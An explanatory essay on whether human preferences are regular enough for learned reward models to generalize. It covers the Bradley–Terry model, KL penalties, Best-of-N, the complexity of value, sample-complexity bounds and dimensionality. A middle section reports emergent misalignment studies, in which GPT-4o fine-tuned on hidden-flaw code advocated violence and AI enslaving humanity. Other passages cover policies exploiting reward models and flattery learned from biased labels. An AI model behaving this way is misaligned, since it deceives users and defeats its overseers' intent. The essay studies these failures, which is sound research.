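# Are human preferences structured enough for learned reward models to generalize?

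## What does a reward model learn, and what would it mean for preferences to be structured?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on records of people choosing between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a second network, the language model that answers users. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several training stages. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers often reward correct answers directly. Reward models remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear or advice is tactful.

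People can label only a tiny share of the responses that a language model might produce, and the reward model has to score the rest. Whether it can do so depends partly on how regular human preferences are. A network might learn regularities from a modest number of examples and extend them to new cases, but if preferences consist mostly of detail, every detail needs its own labels. Three claims need separate evidence: that preferences have structure, that a network trained on people's choices learns it, and that what the network learned still holds after another system has been optimized hard against it.

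### From comparisons to a score

A labeler sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale and an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly keep only which response won and discard how strongly the labeler preferred it. The winning response was only judged better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

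Discarding the strength of preferences is a problem because weak preferences are unstable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people. Ten of them judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. "Slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the paper used only "much better" choices to test its models.

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has been pretrained to predict text. The language model turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, its last hidden state. Developers add a linear layer, which multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results to give the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical recipe, which adds a linear predictor to the last hidden layer of a 72-billion-parameter language model and trains for a single pass through the human comparisons,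 because longer training brought no improvement.

What the network has to fit comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a reward $r$ and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the rewards for A and B into the probability of preferring A. If A's reward is 2.0 and B's is 1.0, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. Rewards of 7.0 and 6.0 give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

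Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over all comparisons. In the example, if a labeler picks A, the loss is 0.31 and a small gradient (0.27) widens the gap between the scores. If a labeler picks B, the loss is 1.31 and a larger gradient (0.73) narrows it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and adds that using the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number.

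The assumption still lets a reward model generalize to comparisons that nobody has made. In a minimal example, people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A's reward then exceeds C's by 2, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Such predictions fail when people's preferences are circular, because no single score can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

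### Optimizing a policy against the score

The language model that developers want to improve is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy produces responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of responses that scored well. Left alone, this would drive the policy toward anything with a high score, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point. They maximize

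$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the policy before optimization, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take a response from the new policy, subtract the log of its old probability from the log of its new one, and average over the new policy's responses. The result is zero if nothing has changed. A policy that always gives an answer which it used to give half the time has moved by log 2, or 0.69.

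*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact form of the best policy under this objective. The policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A point that the network assigns by mistake has the same effect as a point for real merit.

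Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy further. It draws N responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. This amounts to a new policy, and researchers usually calculate its KL divergence from the original as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.8 for 16 draws and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, not an equality as many papers had assumed. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers, one of them good. Four draws miss the good answer one time in sixteen, so the KL divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. With more draws, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, but the formula grows without limit. For long texts, where any exact response is very improbable, the formula is close as long as N is not too large.

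### How far the scores have to carry

At a minimum, a reward model should generalize to new pairs of the same kind, with similar prompts, the same pool of labelers, and responses from the same models. Developers test this by holding out some of the comparisons from training and measuring how often the model gives the higher score to the response that the person chose.

New subjects and new people are further from the training data. A reward model fitted to choices about recipes and emails may have to score legal advice, and one fitted to the choices of hired contractors will shape answers for users who would have chosen differently. Pooling many labelers does not remove the difficulty. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooled comparisons yield one score that depends on whom the developers sampled and how the loss function combines their choices, rather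 than a neutral human preference. Researchers seldom specify whose values they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 91% named no specific group. OpenAI was more candid about InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, writing that the procedure aligned the model mostly to the company's own labelers and researchers.

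The responses furthest from the training comparisons are the unusual ones that an optimized policy produces. Optimization moves the policy toward responses that the reward model scores highly, which include a disproportionate share of those it overrates and may resemble nothing that labelers saw. Lambert's examples include rare tokens (fragments of text) that the policy repeats because they happen to raise the score. This overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls, differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Developers can reduce the distance by collecting new comparisons on the current policy's responses, but further optimization changes those responses again.

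### Three meanings of structure

Suppose that a pretrained model represents each response by an embedding of 1,000 numbers, $x_1$ to $x_{1000}$, and that the true reward is

$$r(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + \dots + x_{999}x_{1000}$$

Whether this toy reward counts as structured depends on what the word means.

One meaning of structure is low effective dimension, where the function depends on only a few directions in its input. Statisticians write such a function as a multi-index model, $f(x) = g(Lx)$, in which a matrix $L$ compresses the input to $k$ numbers and a function $g$ maps those numbers to the output. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, call the smallest $k$ that works the intrinsic dimension. If people cared only about accuracy and politeness, and each were a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, the reward would have dimension 2, no matter how people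 combined the two. The definition also covers yes-or-no verdicts. *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) includes functions of a few thresholds among its examples, and a rule that accepts a response only if it is accurate enough and polite enough is such a function. The toy reward has dimension 1,000 because every direction in the embedding affects it, so no projection onto fewer numbers preserves it.

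Compositional sparsity is a different property. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) defines a compositionally sparse function as a composition of simpler functions, each of which takes at most a small, fixed number of inputs. The number of these simpler functions may grow only polynomially with the number of inputs to the whole function. The toy reward qualifies because 500 multiplications and 499 additions compute it, and each takes two inputs. *On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality* (2025) gives a smaller example, a product of eight inputs that can be multiplied two at a time. So a reward can depend on the whole embedding and still be compositionally sparse. A reward that depends on only a few directions is always compositionally sparse too, since repeated additions of two numbers can compute the value along each direction.

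This property is weak, though. Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has it. This result matters for what deep networks can represent but, as they also stress, it does not guarantee that a learner can discover the parts from examples.

The remaining meaning is short description length, measured as the number of bits needed to specify the reward to a learner that lacks the concept. The toy reward has a short description, because "multiply neighbors and add up" is nearly all of it. If a coin toss set the sign of each of the 500 products, the effective dimension would still be 1,000 and the parts would be as small as before, but the learner would need about 500 more bits, because almost no sequence of coin tosses has a shorter summary. Even a reward with an effective dimension of 1 can need a long description. If it depends on $x_1$ alone, through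 a table with a million arbitrary entries, the description takes at least a million bits.

Effective dimension and description length both depend on where the learner starts. If pretraining had produced a coordinate equal to the toy reward, the toy reward's effective dimension would be 1 instead of 1,000. Every standard reward model is linear in its own last hidden state, so its effective dimension relative to that vector is 1 by construction, whatever people prefer. A measured dimension is therefore informative about preferences only if training on those preferences did not shape the embedding. Similarly, a network that already represents sarcasm needs far fewer bits to encode that people dislike it than a network without the concept.

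### Choices, judgments and values

All of this concerns whatever function the comparisons reflect, and it is not obvious what that is. The word "preference", as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out, can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment in its favor with everything considered. For reward models it helps to separate the choice, the considered judgment and the value. A choice is what the labeler clicks, perhaps in a hurry and under an employer's instructions. A considered judgment is what the same person would conclude after checking the facts and weighing the reasons. A value is something the person cares about, such as honesty, that supplies reasons across many judgments. (Reinforcement learning also uses "value" for a forecast of future reward, which is an unrelated sense.)

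*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose that in 95 of every 100 pairs, the more confident response is also the more accurate one. A reward model that scores confidence and one that scores accuracy would then disagree only on the other five, where a hurried labeler is likely to make mistakes. More labels of the same kind would show more precisely which responses labelers choose, but not which of the two qualities they cared about. Optimizing a policy against the reward model may well weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, since a policy can often sound confident more easily than it can be right.

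*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) makes the related point that the preferences people reveal through their behavior are reliable only for choices they actually encounter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that someone who does not know the reasons behind a choice is unlikely to predict how it extends to new options in ways the chooser would endorse. Favoring simpler models of human decisions does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), whom they cite, showed that it cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically act against their own preferences.

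Their alternative is to model a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs the evaluations against each other where possible, and then decides. The concepts themselves have parts. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, one has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action served that goal. A value could therefore have compositional structure even if no short list of surface features in the text captures it. People may also be unable to weigh some options against each other, and comparison data can hide this. A person who finds two answers equally good and a person who cannot rank them may both split their choices evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers equal rewards in either case.

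Much of the research does not draw these distinctions. Of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for values. This matters because people's choices can follow a pattern that doesn't reflect what they value. For example, labelers tend to favor longer answers, a bias that Lambert lists among the common faults of preference data. This bias is about as low-dimensional as a preference can be. A network that learns it has learned a real regularity that will help it predict the next labeler's choice, even though hardly anyone would name length as something they care about.

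## Why do some expect human values to be too detailed to learn, and others not?

The worry that human values contain too much detail is older than reward models. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that nobody could write a description of human values short enough to program into an AI. More recently, some researchers have concluded that values are among the easier things for a network to learn, because language models absorb so much about them from ordinary text. Part of the disagreement is over what "complex" means. The pessimists usually mean that values take a long description, while the optimists point to a small number of dimensions, or to simple rules that generate many preferences.

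### Complexity and fragility

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to found, states the pessimistic thesis in terms of description length. On this view, if programmers had to give an AI a complete goal and the AI could never consult people afterwards, the goal would have to contain a large amount of information to produce good results. Any goal that fits on a page of code would lead to bad ones.

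Arbital supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. One could try to shorten the list by treating some items as means to others, for example by saying that freedom matters only because it makes people happy. This works for a weak optimizer, since a little more freedom often does make people happier. A powerful optimizer with happiness as its only goal would find a more efficient method, such as keeping brains permanently in their happiest state, and would have no reason to preserve freedom.

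There may also be no end to the qualifications that "happiness" needs. In Arbital's illustration, an AI meant to produce worthwhile happiness first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more, a person living in a simulation. Each correction supplies a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones.

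A single elegant principle might still generate all these facts. Arbital doubts this because most strings of 1,000 bytes have no shorter description. Fewer than one in $10^{23}$ has a description at least ten bytes shorter. This is weak evidence about values, because evolution and culture did not draw them at random from all possible strings. Arbital also concedes that it has no general proof that every proposed principle must fail.

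According to the fragility thesis, an approximate description of human values is not good enough, which makes the length of a full description matter more. If 1,000 bytes specify worthwhile happiness exactly, an AI with 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value instead of 95%, because the missing 50 bytes could be the requirement that somebody is conscious to enjoy the good life. The thesis concerns what happens when a strong optimizer pursues the goal, and a theorem about rewards that omit an attribute makes it precise under certain conditions. A reward model with the same gap might still rank ordinary answers well, since nearly every situation it scores involves conscious people.

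A network may still be able to learn values from examples. Arbital compares specifying worthwhile happiness to writing a formal rule that recognizes pictures of cats. Nobody can write that rule by hand, but networks learn it from labeled pictures. The thesis exempts methods that learn from people, but it still matters for reward models because some of the 1,000 bytes may never affect which of two responses a labeler prefers, and the labels would then carry no information about them.

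Arbital adds that a learner cannot rely on generalization to fill such gaps, because values have no simple core. Factual reasoning has one, which is roughly a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, so brains that evolved to find fruit and avoid snakes could later work out general relativity. If values consist of many independent parts, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of problem may behave badly on a fourth.

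One commenter on the article doubted that it matters exactly how complex human values are. Even if everyone wanted only diamonds, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to one definition of what they want, so they would need an AI that keeps learning from them in any case. The reply was that complexity also affects modest tasks. Someone who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink still has to rule out filling the galaxies with pink cars.

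### Is judging easier than acting?

Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based a forecast on the idea of a missing core in *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities carry over far beyond its training but whose alignment carries over less well. The AI would then pursue a flawed version of what people wanted with growing skill.

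Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, defended the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). People discuss their values constantly, so a network that learns to predict text also learns about values. Developers can then get a working reward model by adding only a small component to the pretrained network. Millidge also argues that judging is generally easier than producing. For example, checking a proof is easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

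The small size of the component added to a pretrained network is weaker evidence that human values have a short description than it seems, because the component relies mostly on what the network has already learned. The description could still be long for a learner that starts from nothing.

The comparison with proofs has limits too. Confirming that a program has no security flaws can be harder than writing it, and judging whether a plan will do more good than harm requires predicting its consequences. A labeler comparing two pieces of legal advice can also find it hard to tell which is better. Children's clear sense of what they want doesn't help here, because the labeler is struggling to judge the facts.

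Millidge's remaining argument is that an AI unsure how good an outcome is can assume it is bad and will usually do fine, whereas an AI unsure how to achieve something has to explore. This safeguard fails if the reward model gives a strange response a high score with full confidence, because there is then no uncertainty to penalize. Millidge accepts a version of this point, agreeing that a policy may find weaknesses in a reward model if developers optimize directly against it without restraint, especially if the policy is the more powerful network.

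*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, argues for Soares's side without assuming that values are complicated. Almost any training task rewards being capable, so developers can make mistakes in designing the task and still get a more capable model. Training a model to have good values leaves much less room for mistakes. If the labels favor agreeableness over sincerity, for example, training selects for agreeableness.

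Capable systems also correct their own factual errors. The essay describes a hypothetical model that has learned to guess, wrongly, that answers involving logarithms start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge, the simulation goes wrong and the model can trace the error. Nothing in the physical world contradicts a value, so a model that has learned to make people dependent on it gets no comparable signal.

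Much of this essay is about the motives a policy acquires, while Millidge mostly asks whether a network can tell good from bad. Both could be right, because a language model may understand sincerity well and still learn to flatter during training. Millidge's arguments apply more directly to a reward model, which only has to judge. But the point about contaminated labels also applies to reward models. If labelers overrate flattery, even the reward model that best predicts their labels will overrate it too.

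### Inferring values from other values

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx thinks human values are much simpler than they appear. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) starts from the fact that people care about far more than their actions reveal. Most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom but have never had occasion to show it. Statistics from other people can fill some of these gaps, as when Spotify recommends an unfamiliar band, but they help little with highly personal circumstances or events that have never happened before.

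People nevertheless predict each other's reactions to new events with ease. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin and is still confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably cares about staying healthy. Values support one another in this way, and a learner that knows some of them can calculate others. The value of an outcome $o$ is

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

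where $r(o)$ is the value that $o$ has for its own sake. The impact on another outcome $x_i$ is the difference that $o$ makes, in the person's own view of the world, to the expected value from whether $x_i$ happens.

Suppose someone values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes a flu vaccine lowers their risk from 15% to 5%. Their expected loss falls from 15 to 5, so the vaccine's impact is +10. If they value the sore arm itself at −2, the vaccination is worth 8. If they instead believed they were already immune, the impact would be zero and the vaccination would be worth −2. The same calculation gives a value for a new nasal spray they have never heard of, with no further data about their choices.

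This is the compositional structure introduced earlier. A learner could use it to derive a very large set of preferences from a smaller set of basic values and a model of the person's beliefs, but it doesn't determine how large that smaller set is. Frankena's list consists of things that people value for their own sake, which are the terms $r(o)$ that the learner cannot calculate. Scorpions and unprecedented catastrophes are easier cases because they threaten almost everything a person cares about. The simulated life in Arbital's example is harder because it may damage nothing else that the person wants. To predict the objection that its friendships are not real, the learner must already know the basic value behind it.

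De Font-Reaulx also criticizes representing values by a single utility function. Such a function can record that someone values both a vaccination and being free of flu, but not that they value one because of the other. The same is true of a reward model's score. The pretrained network that computes the score may well represent the reasons, since texts about vaccines are full of them, but each comparison it is trained on shows only which response was preferred. Knowing the reasons raises a further problem when a preference rests on a false belief. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a person smokes because they think it is harmless. An AI that understands this has to choose between what the person wants and what they would want if they knew smoking was harmful.

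### Ten features or a thousand

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tries to quantify the dispute. Its author suggests that evolution could steer behavior only through a few simple signals in the brain, and that human values are learnable because they had to pass through this bottleneck. On this account, the inconsistency of human values is encouraging, because lossy compression tends to produce inconsistency. The author expresses confidence in the argument's direction but not in its numbers.

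The numbers come from a theorem about learning from demonstrations in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). A learner observes an expert, such as a driver, and tries to do equally well without knowing the expert's reward. Each situation has $k$ features with values between 0 and 1, such as whether the car has just hit another one or is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner knows the features but not the weights.

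Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the learner looks about 10 steps ahead, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ about 100. From $m$ demonstrations the learner estimates the expert's discounted total of each feature, and then searches for a policy (here any rule for choosing actions) with nearly the same totals. Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy that matches the totals earns nearly the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner falls short of the expert by no more than $\varepsilon$ if

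$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

The post sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. For 10 features and the short horizon, the fraction is 200,000 and the logarithm is about 6, which gives 1.2 million demonstrations. For 1,000 features, it is 212 million. With the long horizon, 10 features require 120 million demonstrations and 1,000 features require 21 billion. At either horizon, 1,000 features require 177 times as many demonstrations as 10, which the post rounds to 200. The author concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples.

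But the theorem gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, so fewer may also work, and Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer. In one, the learner had to imitate an expert moving around a grid with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula gives about a billion demonstrations for this task at the post's settings, but the learner came close to the expert's performance after a handful. In another experiment, it learned five driving styles in a simulator, including hitting as many cars as possible, from a single two-minute demonstration of each.

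Most of the gap between 10 and 1,000 features also comes from the method of proof. Abbeel and Ng required the whole list of feature totals to be close to the expert's in Euclidean distance, so each feature needs a more precise estimate as the list gets longer. This is stricter than necessary, because the weights add up to at most 1 and the error in the reward therefore can't exceed the largest error in any one feature. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a bound for a similar algorithm without the factor $k$ in front of the logarithm. They believe their analysis also covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Under this bound, going from 10 to 1,000 features multiplies the sufficient number of demonstrations by only 1.8.

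The permitted error affects the absolute numbers even more. The post describes $\varepsilon = 0.1$ as a tolerance of 10%, but the total reward can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for the short horizon and 100 for the long one, so an error of 0.1 is 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the formula no longer depends on the horizon, and the numbers shrink to thousands or millions. The last row below omits the smaller error terms in the 2007 bound, such as those for imperfect optimization.

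| Bound and permitted error | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 bound, error 0.1, short horizon | 1.2 million | 212 million | 177 |
| 2004 bound, error 0.1, long horizon | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| 2004 bound, error 10% of maximum | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| 2007 bound, error 10% of maximum | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

The calculation therefore doesn't show whether high-dimensional values can be learned, because every row assumes that the learner already knows the relevant features and that the reward is linear in them. For human values, finding the features is a large part of the problem, and Abbeel and Ng listed constructing them automatically as an important open question. They also guarantee only that the learner performs as well as the expert in the same environment, and they stress that the algorithm may never recover the expert's actual reward.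 A reward model, however, has to score responses that no expert has demonstrated.

The evolutionary half of the argument drew a separate objection in the comments. Even if the brain's built-in reward signals are simple, a person's eventual values also depend on a lifetime of complex experience. Similarly, the formula for a language model's loss fits on one line, but what the model learns from its data can be far more complex.

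### The elbow test

The post also proposes an experiment that does not depend on the theorem. Researchers would collect pairwise comparisons on questions about values, train a predictor on $N$ of them, and plot its accuracy on new comparisons as $N$ grows. If values have about 10 dimensions, the author expects accuracy to rise quickly until about 150 comparisons and then level off.

This would be easy to try, but an elbow could have more than one explanation. The author expects it between the order of $k\log k$ and $k^2$. For $k = 10$ these are 23 and 100, but unknown constants multiply both, so an elbow at 50 or 500 would hardly refute the idea. The elbow's location also depends on how consistent the labelers are and how the predictor represents the text. A reward with a thousand dimensions could also produce an elbow if a few of them decided most comparisons.

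Rare considerations are the bigger problem. Suppose that some value decides only one comparison in a thousand. A sample of 150 comparisons has an 86% chance of containing no such case, and a predictor that ignores the value loses at most a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, so the curve would look flat. If the fragility thesis is right, a strong optimizer could still do great damage because the predictor omits that value. An elbow in the curve, like the direct measurements of dimension in preference data, would therefore be good evidence about what governs typical choices but much weaker evidence that nothing important is missing.

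### Emergent misalignment

A commenter on the post pointed to different evidence that values are low-dimensional. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of narrow training can change a language model's behavior broadly, which they named emergent misalignment. For the main experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also recommended violence and said that AI should enslave humanity, in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

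The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave none on the eight selected questions. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same insecure code mostly did not either when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. This suggests that the model generalizes from something like the apparent intention behind the code.

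Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on the study, discusses possible explanations in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but kind otherwise would be a very odd character, with few precedents in the model's training text. A generally malicious character fits the examples equally well and is much more common there. Weaker models were less affected by the insecure code, and Evans suspects they did not fully understand why hiding a flaw from a trusting user is wrong.

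The change to the network can be small. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes follow-up work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations had the same effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to produce the effect. Such an adapter adds the product of two vectors to one weight matrix, so everything it contributes to the matrix's output lies along one direction.

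According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Soligo and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, traced the effect in 2025 to a latent misaligned "persona" controlled by a few directions in the network's activations. Researchers can strengthen or weaken the behavior by moving the activations along these directions. OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes wrote, before answering, that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

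Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such directions exist before the harmful training. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same response under two instructions, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected the supposed speaker. In each of four subject areas, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, that best captured this difference. The resulting subspaces overlapped by about 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random ones.

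Narrow fine-tuning normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing random directions instead had no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that a few directions can control a wide range of bad behavior, at least in this model. But the control is not very selective. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and attempts to edit the misalignment out of the weights after training failed. In a separate test, the answers of the model trained on insecure code were judged no more misaligned than those of a model trained on the educational version, so the test did not reproduce the contrast that Betley and colleagues found.

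*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, and that a model's activations on a question before the harmful training predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* lists competing explanations, some based on the intent that the data imply and others on the training process itself. Which explanation is right remains an open question.

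### Does a simple direction mean a simple concept?

Another commenter on the LessWrong post accepted the experiments but rejected the conclusion. A language model probably has only one direction, or a few, for "elephant" too. But sending an alien the number that measures how far a thought points in that direction wouldn't explain what an elephant is. The number is useful only to a network that already has the concept. Similarly, a direction for goodness may indicate how a model rates something without describing what goodness is.

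The commenter who had raised emergent misalignment largely conceded this and argued instead from the size of the whole network. On this argument, the full concept must lie in the weights that interact with the direction, and the number of those weights is limited. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 gigabytes, which hold some decent approximation of goodness along with everything else the model knows. The commenter also guessed that fewer than ten directions would account for most of the variation in how people rate actions, with general goodness as the first and subtler considerations after it.

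The eight-gigabyte limit is millions of times larger than Arbital's illustrative 1,000 bytes, so it doesn't refute the claim that values have a long description. For a reward model, though, the amount left to learn after pretraining matters more. Suppose that a pretrained network represents a million concepts and that people's preferences depend on ten of them. Specifying which ten takes about 180 bits, plus a few bits for the weight of each. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so a few hundred well-chosen and error-free comparisons could in principle be enough, even if describing the ten concepts from scratch would take an enormous amount of text.

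This calculation depends on the network already having the right concepts. Emergent misalignment is some evidence that it does for blatant malice. That evidence is weaker because developers had already trained both GPT-4o and Nadaf's Qwen model to behave well, and Nadaf leaves open where the directions came from. If that earlier training created them, they show what a network can learn from a large amount of feedback, but are little evidence of what it learns from text alone.

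The experiments also concern a coarse distinction. Evans expects that training on narrow good behavior would spread in much the same way, but notes that developers want something far more specific than general goodness. According to Qureshi (2026), who conducted the interview, researchers have found an internal "dial" that lets them influence malicious behavior but doesn't explain a model's full conception of evil. A model can be misaligned in many ways, and any of them counts as a failure, whereas the constitution that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave is about 100 pages long. Most of the comparisons that a reward model has to get right are between two well-meant answers, where a direction that separates malicious behavior from helpful behavior may be of little use.

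## When can a deep network learn a function of thousands of inputs?

The estimate that a few hundred comparisons could be enough assumed that pretraining had already supplied the ten concepts that matter. A network without those concepts has to learn for itself how to compute a score from its input, which may be an embedding of several thousand numbers. Most functions of that many inputs are infeasible to learn, so success depends on the function belonging to some much smaller class. Mathematicians have identified several such classes. But even if a network of reasonable size can represent a function, there may be no practical method for learning it from examples, and even if there is one, gradient descent, the method used to train real networks, may not find the function.

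### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose we know only that a function changes gradually, so that moving an input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.1. If it has one input between 0 and 1, about ten measurements determine it to within roughly 0.1 everywhere. Two inputs require a grid of 100 points, eight require 100 million, and a thousand would require $10^{1000}$. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and it applies to both the size of the network and the amount of data.

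*Why and When Can Deep* (Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2016) reviews the result for network size. A shallow network, which has one hidden layer, needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d/m}$ units to approximate every function of $d$ inputs with $m$ bounded derivatives to within $\varepsilon$. No other reasonable method of approximating arbitrary functions of this kind does better. With one derivative, eight inputs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives 100 million units. The formulas in this section omit constant factors, which can be large, so they give the rate at which requirements grow rather than the amounts a real system would need.

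For data, the statistician Charles Stone found the best possible rate in 1982. If a function of $d$ inputs has $\beta$ bounded derivatives and a learner receives $n$ noisy values of it, the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks like

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

To reach a typical error of $\varepsilon$, the learner therefore needs about $\varepsilon^{-(2+d/\beta)}$ examples. With two derivatives and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 1,000 examples for two inputs, a million for eight, and $10^{502}$ for a thousand. Halving the error takes 8 times as many examples with two inputs and 64 times as many with eight. (A reward model learns from comparisons instead of noisy values, and comparisons have rates of their own.)

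### Smooth functions, thin data and few directions

The dimension enters Stone's rate only through the ratio $d/\beta$, so enough smoothness can offset a high dimension. A function of 1,000 inputs with 500 bounded derivatives would need about 10,000 examples. But the number of derivatives has to grow with the number of inputs, as Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024) point out in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*. Otherwise, knowing that similar inputs have similar outputs helps little, because in high dimensions even the nearest training example is usually far away. Preferences also seem unlikely to be that smooth. One misplaced decimal point in a drug dose can turn good medical advice into dangerous advice, and a reward can be smooth across that change only if the embedding already places the two texts far apart.

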